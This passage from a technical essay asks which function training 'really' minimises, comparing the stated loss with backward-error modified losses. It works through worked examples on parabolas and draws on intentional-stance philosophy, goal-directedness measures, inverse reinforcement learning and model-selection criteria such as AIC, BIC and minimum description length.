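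*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) applies this view to trained AI agents. After training, an agent with frozen parameters receives no reward, but it still acts as if it were optimising the reward from training. The paper calls the agent's utility "a kind of fiction" and argues that it should be judged by how well it predicts behaviour. By that standard, the modified loss can count as the objective even though it never appears in the code.

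### Two formal measures

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned Dennett's idea into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They compare two kinds of description of a system. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs, and an agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action towards it. Each kind starts with probability one half, which Bayes' rule updates according to how well that kind predicts the observed behaviour.

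The test system moved around a small grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. The agent description treated the balloons as the system's possible goals, while the device description assumed that each move depended only on the last move and the contents of the cell in front. Each description's score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the observed moves, so lower is better. When the system ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description scored 18.0 and the agent description 37.5, which makes the device description almost certain. When the system went straight to the magenta balloon, the device description scored 18.2 and the agent description 11.3, which gives the agent description a probability of about 0.999.

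Bayes' rule can favor one description even when both predict badly. For 100 random moves, the device description scored 141.6 and the other scored 144.1, which gives the device description a probability of 0.92. Guessing uniformly among the four moves would have scored about 138.6, better than either. The predictive-fit criterion has the same weakness, because it selects the best candidate on the list however badly that candidate predicts.

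Orseau and colleagues also discuss three of Dennett's examples. For a falling stone, Newtonian physics predicts better than "it wants to reach the ground", which doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. For a game-playing program, the goal-based description is better, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of the program's weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, since its rule and its goal are about equally simple. Gradient descent resembles the thermostat, because one line of code describes it as a device, and that line contains L, the function that a goal-based description would name.

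In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score how far a system pursues a goal. They start with a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. For every level of success the system could reach, they find the most random behaviour that achieves it, which assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. The score is the expected log-probability that the best-fitting of these behaviours gives to the system's actual choices, minus the log-probability from uniform guessing.

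In one example, a mouse moves towards a piece of cheese with probability 0.8. The best-fitting behaviour scores −0.50 and uniform guessing scores −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the highest possible value. A mouse that always moves away from it has the same value, because the measure also counts behaviour that reliably minimises the utility.

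Their experiments include a case where the best-predicting goal differs from the one that defined the behaviour. They computed optimal behaviour for reaching any square in a goal region of a small grid, then made the region larger. As it grew, the true reward became less predictive, since many routes did well on it. The score stayed high when they searched over utility functions instead, because the optimal agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a narrower utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves better. Searching for the best-predicting function therefore makes a regularity in the route part of the goal.

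Both measures need a way to predict behaviour from a goal. Orseau and colleagues assume mostly optimal actions with some errors, and MacDermott and colleagues assume the most random behaviour at each level of success. Neither assumption suits gradient descent, because an optimal agent with L as its goal would jump straight to a minimum, whereas training moves there in small local steps. For training, the update rule is what predicts behaviour from the goal.

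MacDermott and colleagues' measure also does not depend on the scale of the utility function, whereas the predictive-fit criterion depends on the scale of the loss, because gradient flow on 2L moves twice as fast as gradient flow on L. If we allow the flow any constant speed, flow on L fits the run on θ²/2 with h = 0.5 exactly, at 1.386 times normal speed. No single speed fits two parameters with curvatures 1 and 0.1, because they need 1.386 and 1.026 times normal speed.

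### Recovering an objective from a learning run

A limited search found no work that applies Dennett's stance to the training algorithm. The closest work comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) studies an agent that is still learning.

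Ramponi and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner updates its parameters by gradient ascent on its expected reward. In the simplest case, the observer sees the parameters after each update and knows the learning rates. Gradient ascent then predicts every parameter change for any given set of weights, and they choose the weights with the smallest total squared error. This is the predictive-fit criterion with gradient ascent as its rule. If the learner follows that rule exactly, its true reward has zero error, so the method needs no correction for step size.

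The weights are unique only if the observed gradients vary enough to separate the features. Otherwise several sets of weights fit equally well, and Ramponi and colleagues choose one by penalizing large weights. If the learning rates are also unknown, the data cannot determine the scale of the reward, because doubling every learning rate and halving the reward gives the same predicted updates.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) also assumes an update rule: stochastic gradient steps with a known and sufficiently small learning rate. Rudoler and colleagues, who recovered Barrett and Dherin's penalty from data, instead compared the updates with gradient flow. Each method returned the function implied by its assumed update rule.

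### How the winner depends on the update rule

For θ²/2 with h = 0.5, the table gives the total squared error over the first two steps.

| Function | Gradient flow | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.025 | 0 |
| Modified loss | 0.0026 | 0.028 |

Gradient descent on the modified loss corrects for the finite steps twice, and is about as inaccurate as gradient flow on L, which doesn't correct for them.

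A modified loss can therefore predict training better than L only if we exclude the update rule that the code uses. With momentum, whether a modified loss exists also depends on the rule we choose. Momentum can follow gradient descent on a modified loss exactly even when no gradient flow matches it beyond the first correction.

### Functions that agree on one run

Fixing the rule as gradient descent does not leave L as the only winner. Each step depends only on the gradient at the current point, so we can add to L any function whose gradient is zero at the points the run visits. The run on θ²/2 with h = 0.5 visits 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The function

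K = 2θ⁴ − (14/3)θ³ + (7/2)θ² − θ

has slope 8(θ − 1)(θ − 0.5)(θ − 0.25), which is zero at all three points. Gradient descent on L + K therefore makes the same three moves, from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. But L + K has its only minimum at θ ≈ 0.171, where L has none. The runs separate at the next step, when gradient descent on L goes to 0.0625 and gradient descent on L + K goes back up to 0.227.

Recording more steps rules out this K, but in higher dimensions even a complete run can be consistent with other functions. For example, if L = (x² + y²)/2 and the run starts from (1, 0), gradient descent stays on the line y = 0, where the gradient of y² is zero. Subtracting y² from L gives (x² − y²)/2, which therefore produces the same complete run. The run converges to (0, 0), which is the minimum of L but a saddle point of the new function.

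For real networks, far more losses produce the same run. A run of 10,000 steps lies in a flat subspace of at most 10,000 dimensions, even if the network has a billion parameters. The squared distance from that subspace has zero gradient everywhere on it, so we can add any multiple of it to the loss, positive or negative, without changing the run.

MacDermott and colleagues face a similar problem, since if we can choose any utility function, we can invent one that rewards exactly what a given deterministic system does. They avoid this by defining utility over outcomes rather than actions, and mention penalizing complex functions as an alternative.

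More starting points also help. If gradient descent on F takes the same step as gradient descent on L from every point, the two gradients are equal everywhere, so F is L plus a constant. With gradient flow, even matching the runs from every starting point does not determine the loss, because on the parabola oscillating losses fit all the runs exactly.

### One overshooting run, several winners

On the parabola θ²/2 with h = 1.5, so that hλ = 1.5, gradient descent goes from 1 to −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on. The modified loss is 0.875θ². If we fix gradient flow as the rule and measure the total squared error, the best function depends on what we want to predict and over what length of time.

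| What the flow has to match | Error, flow on L | Error, flow on modified loss | Best function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position after one step | 0.523 | 0.328 | θ, error 0 |
| Positions over two steps | 0.563 | 0.388 | Steep bowls centred at −0.125, error approaching 0.281 |
| Positions over the whole run | 0.586 | 0.409 | Ever steeper bowls centred at 0, error approaching 0.333 |
| Distances from the minimum over the whole run | 0.135 | 0.263 | 0.231θ², error 0 |

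The function θ best predicts a single step because its flow moves left at constant speed and reaches −0.5 at exactly the right time. The flow then continues to −2, while gradient descent turns back. For longer records of position, no best function exists, since a steeper bowl always predicts slightly better. The modified loss beats L in these rows only because its flow gets close to zero sooner, and zero is a good compromise between positions on both sides of it.

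If we ignore which side of the minimum the run is on, gradient flow on L predicts the run better than gradient flow on the modified loss. Gradient descent halves its distance from the minimum at every step, and both flows approach the minimum faster than that. Gradient flow on 0.231θ² would match the halving exactly. This loss is flatter than L, so the correction that would improve the prediction has the opposite sign to Barrett and Dherin's.

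The principal flow of Rosca and colleagues reproduces every position. On this parabola, it is gradient flow on (0.231 − 1.047i)θ², whose real part is the function that best predicts the distances. But complex numbers have no order, so we cannot say that training lowers the complex function. If we instead fix gradient descent as the rule, L predicts every row exactly, whereas gradient descent on the modified loss multiplies θ by −1.625 at each step and diverges.

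### What we have to fix

The examples show that "best" has no meaning until we have made several choices.

| Choice | Some options | Example of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Update rule | Gradient descent, gradient flow, a flow with adjustable speed | On θ²/2 with h = 0.5, L is exact under gradient descent but loses to the modified loss under gradient flow |
| Target of prediction | Each position, the average path, the final distribution | On (θ² − 1)²/4 with h = 1.1, a flow can predict the average position of 0.965 but not the two points of the cycle |
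| Error measure | Squared distance between parameters, distance from the minimum, difference in loss or network output | With hλ = 1.5, the modified loss is closer on positions and L is closer on distances |
| Horizon | One step, a fixed number of steps, the whole run | With hλ = 1.5, the best resting point is −0.125 over two steps and 0 over the whole run |
| Starting points | One run, many runs, every point | L and L + K agree on three steps from θ = 1 and differ from almost anywhere else |
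| Range of step sizes | The one used, an interval, all of them | The exact modified loss for h = 0.5 predicts worse than L at h = 0.1 |

Squared distance between parameters is an especially problematic error measure for ReLU networks, because it counts a rescaling of two layers as an error even when the output stays the same. A function could therefore predict the network's outputs perfectly and still have a large error.

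### Three replies

The simplest reply is to choose gradient flow as the rule by convention. Gradient flow never increases the function it follows, whereas gradient descent can. Rosca and colleagues also point out that continuous paths are often easier to analyse, and many proofs about discrete steps began as proofs about continuous paths. Once the rule, target and other choices are fixed, the comparison between L and the modified loss has a definite answer.

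These are good reasons for studying gradient flow, but they don't show that the function that wins under gradient flow is the objective of training. MacDermott and colleagues can justify their link between goals and behaviour by the principle of assuming as little as possible, but a similar principle would hardly favour gradient flow over the rule in the code. The convention also fails beyond the first correction, where usually no modified loss exists, and when hλ exceeds 1.

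Another reply is to require one account that works at every step size. For L = θ²/2, the exact modified loss at h = 0.5 is 0.693θ². If we keep this function but change h to 0.1, its flow takes θ from 1 to 0.871 in one step. Gradient descent reaches 0.9 and the flow on L reaches 0.905, so the flow on L is now much more accurate. L with the gradient descent rule is exact for both step sizes.

A defender of the modified loss can offer the whole formula L + (h/4)‖g‖² as the single account. This works well for small steps, but the formula contains L, and its second term comes from the step size. The formula also weakens the argument from the two engineers, whose runs look alike only until the settings change. If both halve their step size, the penalty in the first engineer's code stays the same, while the implicit penalty in the second engineer's run halves.

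MacDermott and colleagues note the same weakness in their own measure, which scores how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations the system actually encounters. Two almost identical systems can get very different scores if an early choice leads them into different situations. They suggest that a true goal, unlike a spurious one, might still predict behaviour when the situation changes, but they leave this idea to future work. L does better on the corresponding test for training, which is to change the step size, the starting point or the batches and check which description still predicts well without refitting.

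The remaining reply is to accept that the objective depends on how training is described. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises the intentional stance as roughly the claim that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. It is then consistent to say that L is the objective of training described as gradient descent and that the modified loss is the approximate objective of the same training described as a smooth flow with small steps.

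McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that every system in their framework has at least one interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs, though it may be trivial. Even an observer who knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs is generally left with many interpretations. Each one pairs a goal with an environment that the system supposedly believes it is in, and changing that environment changes which goals fit. In training, the update rule similarly affects which objectives fit. McGregor and colleagues regard the freedom to choose among interpretations as a strength, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) likewise treats the stance as optional.

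This position is consistent, and it doesn't make every claim about objectives equally good. Once all the choices are fixed, some functions predict better than others, and anyone can check which. But it removes the grounds for calling the modified loss the real or hidden objective and L merely the apparent one, because neither description has priority. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* similarly proposes that we stop debating whether AI systems are agents and instead ask how much sense it makes to consider them as agents.

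### Predicting a path and minimising a function

All three replies concern how to choose the best predictor. None of them shows that training minimises the function that predicts it best.

L and L + (h/4)‖g‖² have the same global minima whenever L has any, so they are the same objective if an objective is defined by its global minima. Barrett and Dherin also prove that the local minima of L remain local minima of the modified loss. They conclude that, at step sizes where the modified loss is a good approximation, the penalty does not help gradient descent escape a local minimum.

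MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a target only through certain intermediate variables, it scores at least as high for pursuing those variables as for pursuing the target. In a two-move version of the mouse example, the mouse is at least as goal-directed towards its final position as towards the cheese it reaches there. A high score for predicting behaviour therefore cannot show whether the system pursues the target or the intermediate variables for their own sake.

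A modified loss can predict training better than the original loss L and still have a minimum that the run passes without stopping. On the cubic loss L = −θ³/3 with h = 0.1, the modified loss predicts the first step from θ = 1 better than L does, and its gradient flow converges to its minimum at θ = 10. But gradient descent reaches 9.9 at step 11 and 19.7 at step 12, and the modified loss rises from then on.

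## Weighing accuracy against simplicity

When several functions predict a run equally well, the obvious way to break the tie is to choose the simplest, and this sometimes works. For example, infinitely many oscillating losses fit every gradient descent run on the parabola exactly, but the loss without the oscillation has the shortest formula.

But the simplest function that fits a run may not be the loss in the code. If that loss is L = (x² + y²)/2 and the run starts at (1, 0), x²/2 also fits and is shorter than L. The function (x² − y²)/2 fits too and is as long as L, so we can't choose between those two by simplicity.

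More often, one candidate fits better and another is shorter. For example, with the quadratic loss L = λθ²/2 and hλ = 0.1, gradient descent multiplies θ by 0.9 at each step, so 100 steps from θ = 1 end at about 0.0000266. Gradient flow on L ends 71% too high. Adding one correction to L reduces the error to 3.7%, two to 0.27% and three to 0.02%. Each correction makes the error more than ten times smaller but the formula longer, so choosing among them requires deciding how much extra length a given reduction in error justifies.

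### Criteria that count parameters

The best-known exchange rates come from statistics, where a model is a family of hypotheses with adjustable parameters. The family of parabolas contains every straight line, so its best member always fits the data at least as well as the best line does. Part of that better fit comes from following the noise. Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, describe a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike that estimates how accurately a model will predict new data. Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022), in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, give the resulting Akaike information criterion:

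AIC = −2 log ℒ + 2k

The Akaike information criterion is 2k − 2 ln ℒ, where k is the number of adjustable parameters and ℒ is the probability that the model's best-fitting member gives to the data. A lower value is better. The 2k term corrects for fitting noise. In a large data set, each parameter raises the log-likelihood of the old data by about ½ by fitting chance features, and fitting those features lowers the log-likelihood of new data by about ½. The log-likelihood of the old data is therefore too high by about 1 per parameter, and the criterion doubles this to 2. So a simpler model can predict new data better even if the world is complicated.

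The Bayesian information criterion is meant for judging how probable each model is, given the data:

BIC = −2 log ℒ + k log n

With n = 100 data points, log n is 4.6, so the penalty per parameter is more than twice as large as under AIC. Fatollahi and Alishahi note a general difficulty with this approach. A family is always at least as probable as any smaller family it contains, so it is hard to explain a preference for the smaller one in terms of probability.

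AIC and BIC do not penalise the corrections to the loss. The coefficient in (h/4)‖g‖² comes from a Taylor expansion and h is known, so the number of fitted parameters, k, is zero for L, for the modified loss and for every longer series. Both criteria therefore depend only on the fit, and they favour adding corrections as long as the fit improves.

AIC and BIC penalize a coefficient that we fit to the run. Suppose that λ = 1 and h = 0.1, and that we measure θ after each of the 100 steps with a random error of about 10%. Fitting c in L + c‖g‖² to these measurements gives about 0.0268, slightly above h/4 = 0.025. On average, this fitted loss scores about 1 point worse on AIC and 3.6 points worse on BIC than an exact prediction with no parameters. The loss with only the first derived correction scores 4.4 points worse on both, and the loss with the first two scores 0.03 points worse. The fitted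 coefficient therefore scores better than one derived correction and worse than two, although two corrections make a longer formula.

Parameter counting is also easy to cheat. We can pick the best-fitting curve after seeing the data and declare it a model with a single member, so that k is zero. Forster and Sober called this the sub-family problem. Fatollahi and Alishahi argue that balancing fit against simplicity is reliable only if we have a reason, independent of the current data, to consider each model. The corrections meet this condition because we can derive them before running anything. The function L + K from the previous section does not, because we built K from the points that the run had visited.

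### Charging for the formula

A different approach measures everything in bits. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, introduces the idea, which is due to Jorma Rissanen. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) states it as the claim that the best explanation of a set of data is the shortest description of that data. The simplest version, set out in the study notes *Grünwald 2004 (part 2)*, selects the hypothesis that minimises the sum

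bits to state the hypothesis + bits to state the data with the help of the hypothesis

The encyclopedia entry *Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the length of the data part as −log₂ q(data), where q(data) is the probability of the data under the hypothesis. An outcome with probability 1/8 therefore takes 3 bits. The total description length also includes the length of the hypothesis, so unlike AIC and BIC, it penalizes a long formula even if the formula has no adjustable parameters.

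For the 100-step run, we can measure each candidate's complexity by writing down the factor by which it multiplies θ in one step and counting five bits per symbol, which is enough for an alphabet of 32. Gradient flow on L multiplies θ by e^(−hλ), which has seven symbols and takes 35 bits. With one correction, the factor becomes e^(−hλ−hhλλ/2), which takes 70 bits. Each later correction adds nine symbols, such as −(hλ)^3/3, so two corrections take 115 bits and three take 160.

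To count the bits for the data, suppose each measurement of θ has a random error whose typical size is a fixed fraction s of θ. If a flow's decay per step is off by d, its prediction of ln θ at step n is off by nd, which adds (nd)²/(2s² ln 2) bits on average. The table gives the bits for the formula plus these extra bits. It leaves out the bits for the noise itself, which are the same for every candidate.

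| hλ | Steps | Measurement noise | No correction | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | a factor of 2 | **50** | 70 | 115 | 160 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10% | 736 | **73** | 115 | 160 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1% | 70,168 | 387 | **117** | 160 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.1% | 7 million | 31,792 | 295 | **161** |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1% | 115 | **70** | 115 | 160 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1% | 69 million | 313,055 | 1,894 | **171** |
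| 0.01 | 100 | 1% | **41** | 70 | 115 | 160 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 1% | 1.3 million | 24,189 | 670 | **174** |

More precise measurements justify more corrections. At a precision of one part in ten million, roughly that of the 32-bit numbers many training programs store, the scores for six and seven corrections are within one bit of each other.

A longer run also justifies more corrections, because the error in ln θ grows in proportion to n and the total number of bits it adds grows roughly as the cube of the run length. This assumes that the noise is proportional to θ. If every measurement is instead off by about 0.01, θ falls below the noise after 44 steps, and later measurements add almost no information. One correction is then best, at 70 bits against 83 for none, and extending the run beyond 100 steps doesn't change that.

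Optimal truncation depends only on the error, while description length also counts the bits needed for each term. On the parabola with hλ below 1, the series converges and every correction reduces the error, so the error alone never gives a reason to stop. A divergent series has a number of terms that minimizes the error, and description length never keeps more than that if it measures error the same way, because further terms add bits and fit worse. Halving h doubles the number of terms in the theoretical bound for optimal truncation, but description length tends to keep fewer terms when h is smaller, because there is less error left for them to remove. When hλ falls from 0.1 to 0.01 at 1% noise, the best number of corrections by description length falls from two to none, or to one if we take 1,000 steps to cover the same time.

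### The language sets the price

The table covers only truncated series. The closed form for the decay rate, −ln(1 − hλ)/h, gives the factor e^(ln(1−hλ)), which has eleven symbols, takes 55 bits and has no error. It beats every truncated series in the table except in the two rows where no correction is best. Regis and Chewi also use this closed form as a first illustration of backward error analysis.

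The exponential and the logarithm in that factor cancel, leaving 1 − hλ. This is gradient descent on L, which is exact and takes four symbols, or 20 bits, to write. In this language it scores best in every row. So the exact modified loss is the stated loss and its discrete rule, plus two operations that cancel.

The result depends on what the language can express. If gradient flow is the only rule available and we count only the bits needed to describe the decay rate, L takes 5 bits, L with one correction takes 35, and the closed form takes 50. At 10% noise over 100 steps, the total for one correction is 38 bits, so it now beats the closed form, and gradient descent is no longer a candidate. If instead the language allows only functions whose gradient flow we follow, and L has several parameters, we usually cannot write the second correction at all, because it isn't the gradient of a function.

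The length of a formula also matters much less for real networks. Stating L takes a huge number of bits, because it means stating the architecture and the training data, but every candidate contains L, so the candidates differ only in the few dozen symbols of their corrections. A record of 100 steps of a million parameters contains 100 million numbers. If the first correction saves a thousandth of a bit on each, it saves 100,000 bits in total, far more than it takes to state its formula. With that much data, comparing the derived corrections by description length is almost the same as comparing them by fit alone, as long as the discrete rule is not on the list.

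### Two patterns in the same data

Description length counts one bit of error the same as one bit of formula. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that people may reasonably weigh the two differently. In his example, a program printed the same row of black bars in a set of pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots, and added different amounts of random noise. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the noise is low, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can find that description.

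Gradient flow on L and the modified loss both pass this test for the 100-step run, so both are real patterns in the same data. Listing 100 positions to a precision of 1% takes about 1,000 bits. The table assumed the true noise level for every candidate. If we instead allow gradient flow on L errors of about 31%, its typical error over the run, it describes the run in about 740 bits. The modified loss, with an allowance of about 2.3%, needs about 400.

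Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on what comes next in a series of data. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a more complicated pattern and makes fewer errors. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones replies that Brown works much harder for each prediction, and that he himself gets just as rich by making more bets. Dennett thinks the choice may depend on how dangerous errors are, how quickly we can recognise the simple pattern and how much calculation we can do. Engineers choose the simpler pattern when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's.

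Dennett then makes a stronger claim, using an example in which Jones and Brown each interpret the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella. They sometimes make opposite predictions, even about whether she will kill herself. Each is sometimes right, and there may be no pattern in their successes that would let either improve his interpretation. In that case, Dennett says, no deeper fact settles which of them describes Ella's real beliefs.

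The first part of this fits training well. The flow on L and the flow on the modified loss are like the patterns of Jones and Brown, and so are the central flow and rod flow, which treat different amounts of the oscillation as noise. The case of Ella fits much less well. On the parabola with hλ below 1, a longer series beats a shorter one at every step, so the successes are not split between them. Gradient descent on L, written in one-step factors, is also both shorter and more accurate than any of the flows. Jones can defend his pattern because Brown's takes more work to use, but gradient descent on L takes no extra work in that form.

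Dennett would probably not accept that this settles the matter. He wrote the program that printed the pictures, yet he argues that it can be rational to ignore how a pattern came about and organise the data by the simplest description. His other example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one short rule, which predicts every cell perfectly. Someone could build a chess-playing computer out of about ten trillion cells, and the easiest way to predict its next move would still be to look for a good chess move. A modified loss can make prediction easier in the same way. On the two-parameter loss (1 − ab)²/2, the formula L·(1 + (h/2)(a² + b²)) shows that larger steps should favour smaller a² + b², without our having to run anything. The update rule is shorter and exact, but we'd have to run it many times to notice the pattern. Description length doesn't capture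 this difference because it measures the length of a formula, not the work of using it.

*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test than Dennett's, based on how hard it is to interpret a system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the system has the pattern to a high degree, a short program should be able to compute the interpretation. The modified loss would probably still pass this test at small step sizes, since the only translation needed is to match step n with time nh on the flow.

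### Splitting behaviour into a rule and an objective

The freedom to choose a rule along with an objective leads to a harder problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies this problem for people. It models a person as a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer tries to work out both from the behaviour alone.

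Any reward function can be paired with a planner that fits the observed behaviour, because the planner can ignore the reward and output that behaviour. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. They also cite a result implying that, whatever an agent does on the person's behalf, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible.

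We might hope that the simplest pair is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair, and they show in a few steps that this does not help:

1. Take the simplest pair that fits. Applying its planner to its reward gives the behaviour, so a program for the pair becomes a program for the behaviour with very little added.
2. From the behaviour, a few more symbols produce a degenerate pair. One consists of the planner that ignores its reward, together with a reward of zero. Another consists of a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, together with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
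3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair.

If we reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, its behaviour stays the same and we add almost no complexity. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, in which these operations are short, because in an artificial language the single symbol 0 could stand for any pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that the pair matching our ordinary judgements is much longer than the degenerate ones. It has to specify every human bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They conclude that we need what they call normative assumptions about rewards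 or planners, which observation cannot supply.

In training, the update rule corresponds to the planner and the loss to the reward, and the same degenerate pairs arise. Gradient ascent on −L takes the same steps as gradient descent on L. So does a rule that subtracts hg from θ regardless of the function it is given, paired with the zero function. These pairs reproduce every run from every starting point at every step size, so no further runs could rule them out.

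The claim about length does not hold here. Gradient descent on L is about as short as any pair that reproduces the runs, so it ties with the degenerate pairs on simplicity instead of ranking below them. We also have the training code, while an observer of people has nothing equivalent. If we accept that the rule is gradient descent, the gradient at every point fixes L up to a constant. The code can therefore take the place of a normative assumption, but applying the predictive-fit criterion with gradient flow ignores that information.

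Even the code doesn't always determine a unique split between the loss and the update rule. For example, a programmer can implement weight decay by adding (γ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, which gives the update θ − h(g + γθ), or by shrinking the weights in the update rule, which gives (1 − hγ)θ − hg. These updates are equal, so the two programs train identically. But if the objective is whatever function the code differentiates, the programs have different objectives, because only the first includes the penalty in its loss.

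### Other reasons to prefer a description

Criteria other than brevity select different functions. Requiring the loss to be smooth leaves one exact fit on the parabola when hλ is below 1, but usually leaves none over an interval that contains both a maximum and a minimum. This requirement also excludes the losses of ReLU networks, even though the training code uses them.

Another virtue is a single form that applies at every step size. With λ = 1, the fitted loss L + 0.0268‖g‖² gives exactly the right decay rate, 1.054, at h = 0.1, the step size of the run we used for fitting. At h = 0.5 the true rate is 1.386. The fitted loss still gives 1.054, whereas L + (h/4)‖g‖² gives 1.25. At h = 0.01 the true rate is 1.005, which L + (h/4)‖g‖² matches to three decimal places, while the fitted loss is about 5% too high. The h-dependent formula is slightly worse on the fitted run but much better at the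 other two step sizes. Forster and Sober's argument explains why a model with fewer adjustable parameters may predict better on new data from the same source. It does not cover this case, because a new step size changes the source. The h-dependent formula does better here because we derived how the penalty depends on h. The closed form and the discrete rule also apply at every step size, and they are exact.

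The clearest advantage of the modified loss is in designing regularisers. It isolates a term, ‖g‖², that we can add to the loss at any strength without changing the step size. With this explicit penalty, Barrett and Dherin reached flat minima that larger steps could not have reached. The update θ − hg alone gives no reason to try this. The longer series is less useful here, because a second correction that isn't the gradient of any function can't be added to a loss.

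However, a penalty can be a good regulariser even if the modified loss predicts ordinary training poorly. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the explicit penalty improves test accuracy by lowering the sharpness limit, an effect that would not depend on how accurate the prediction is.
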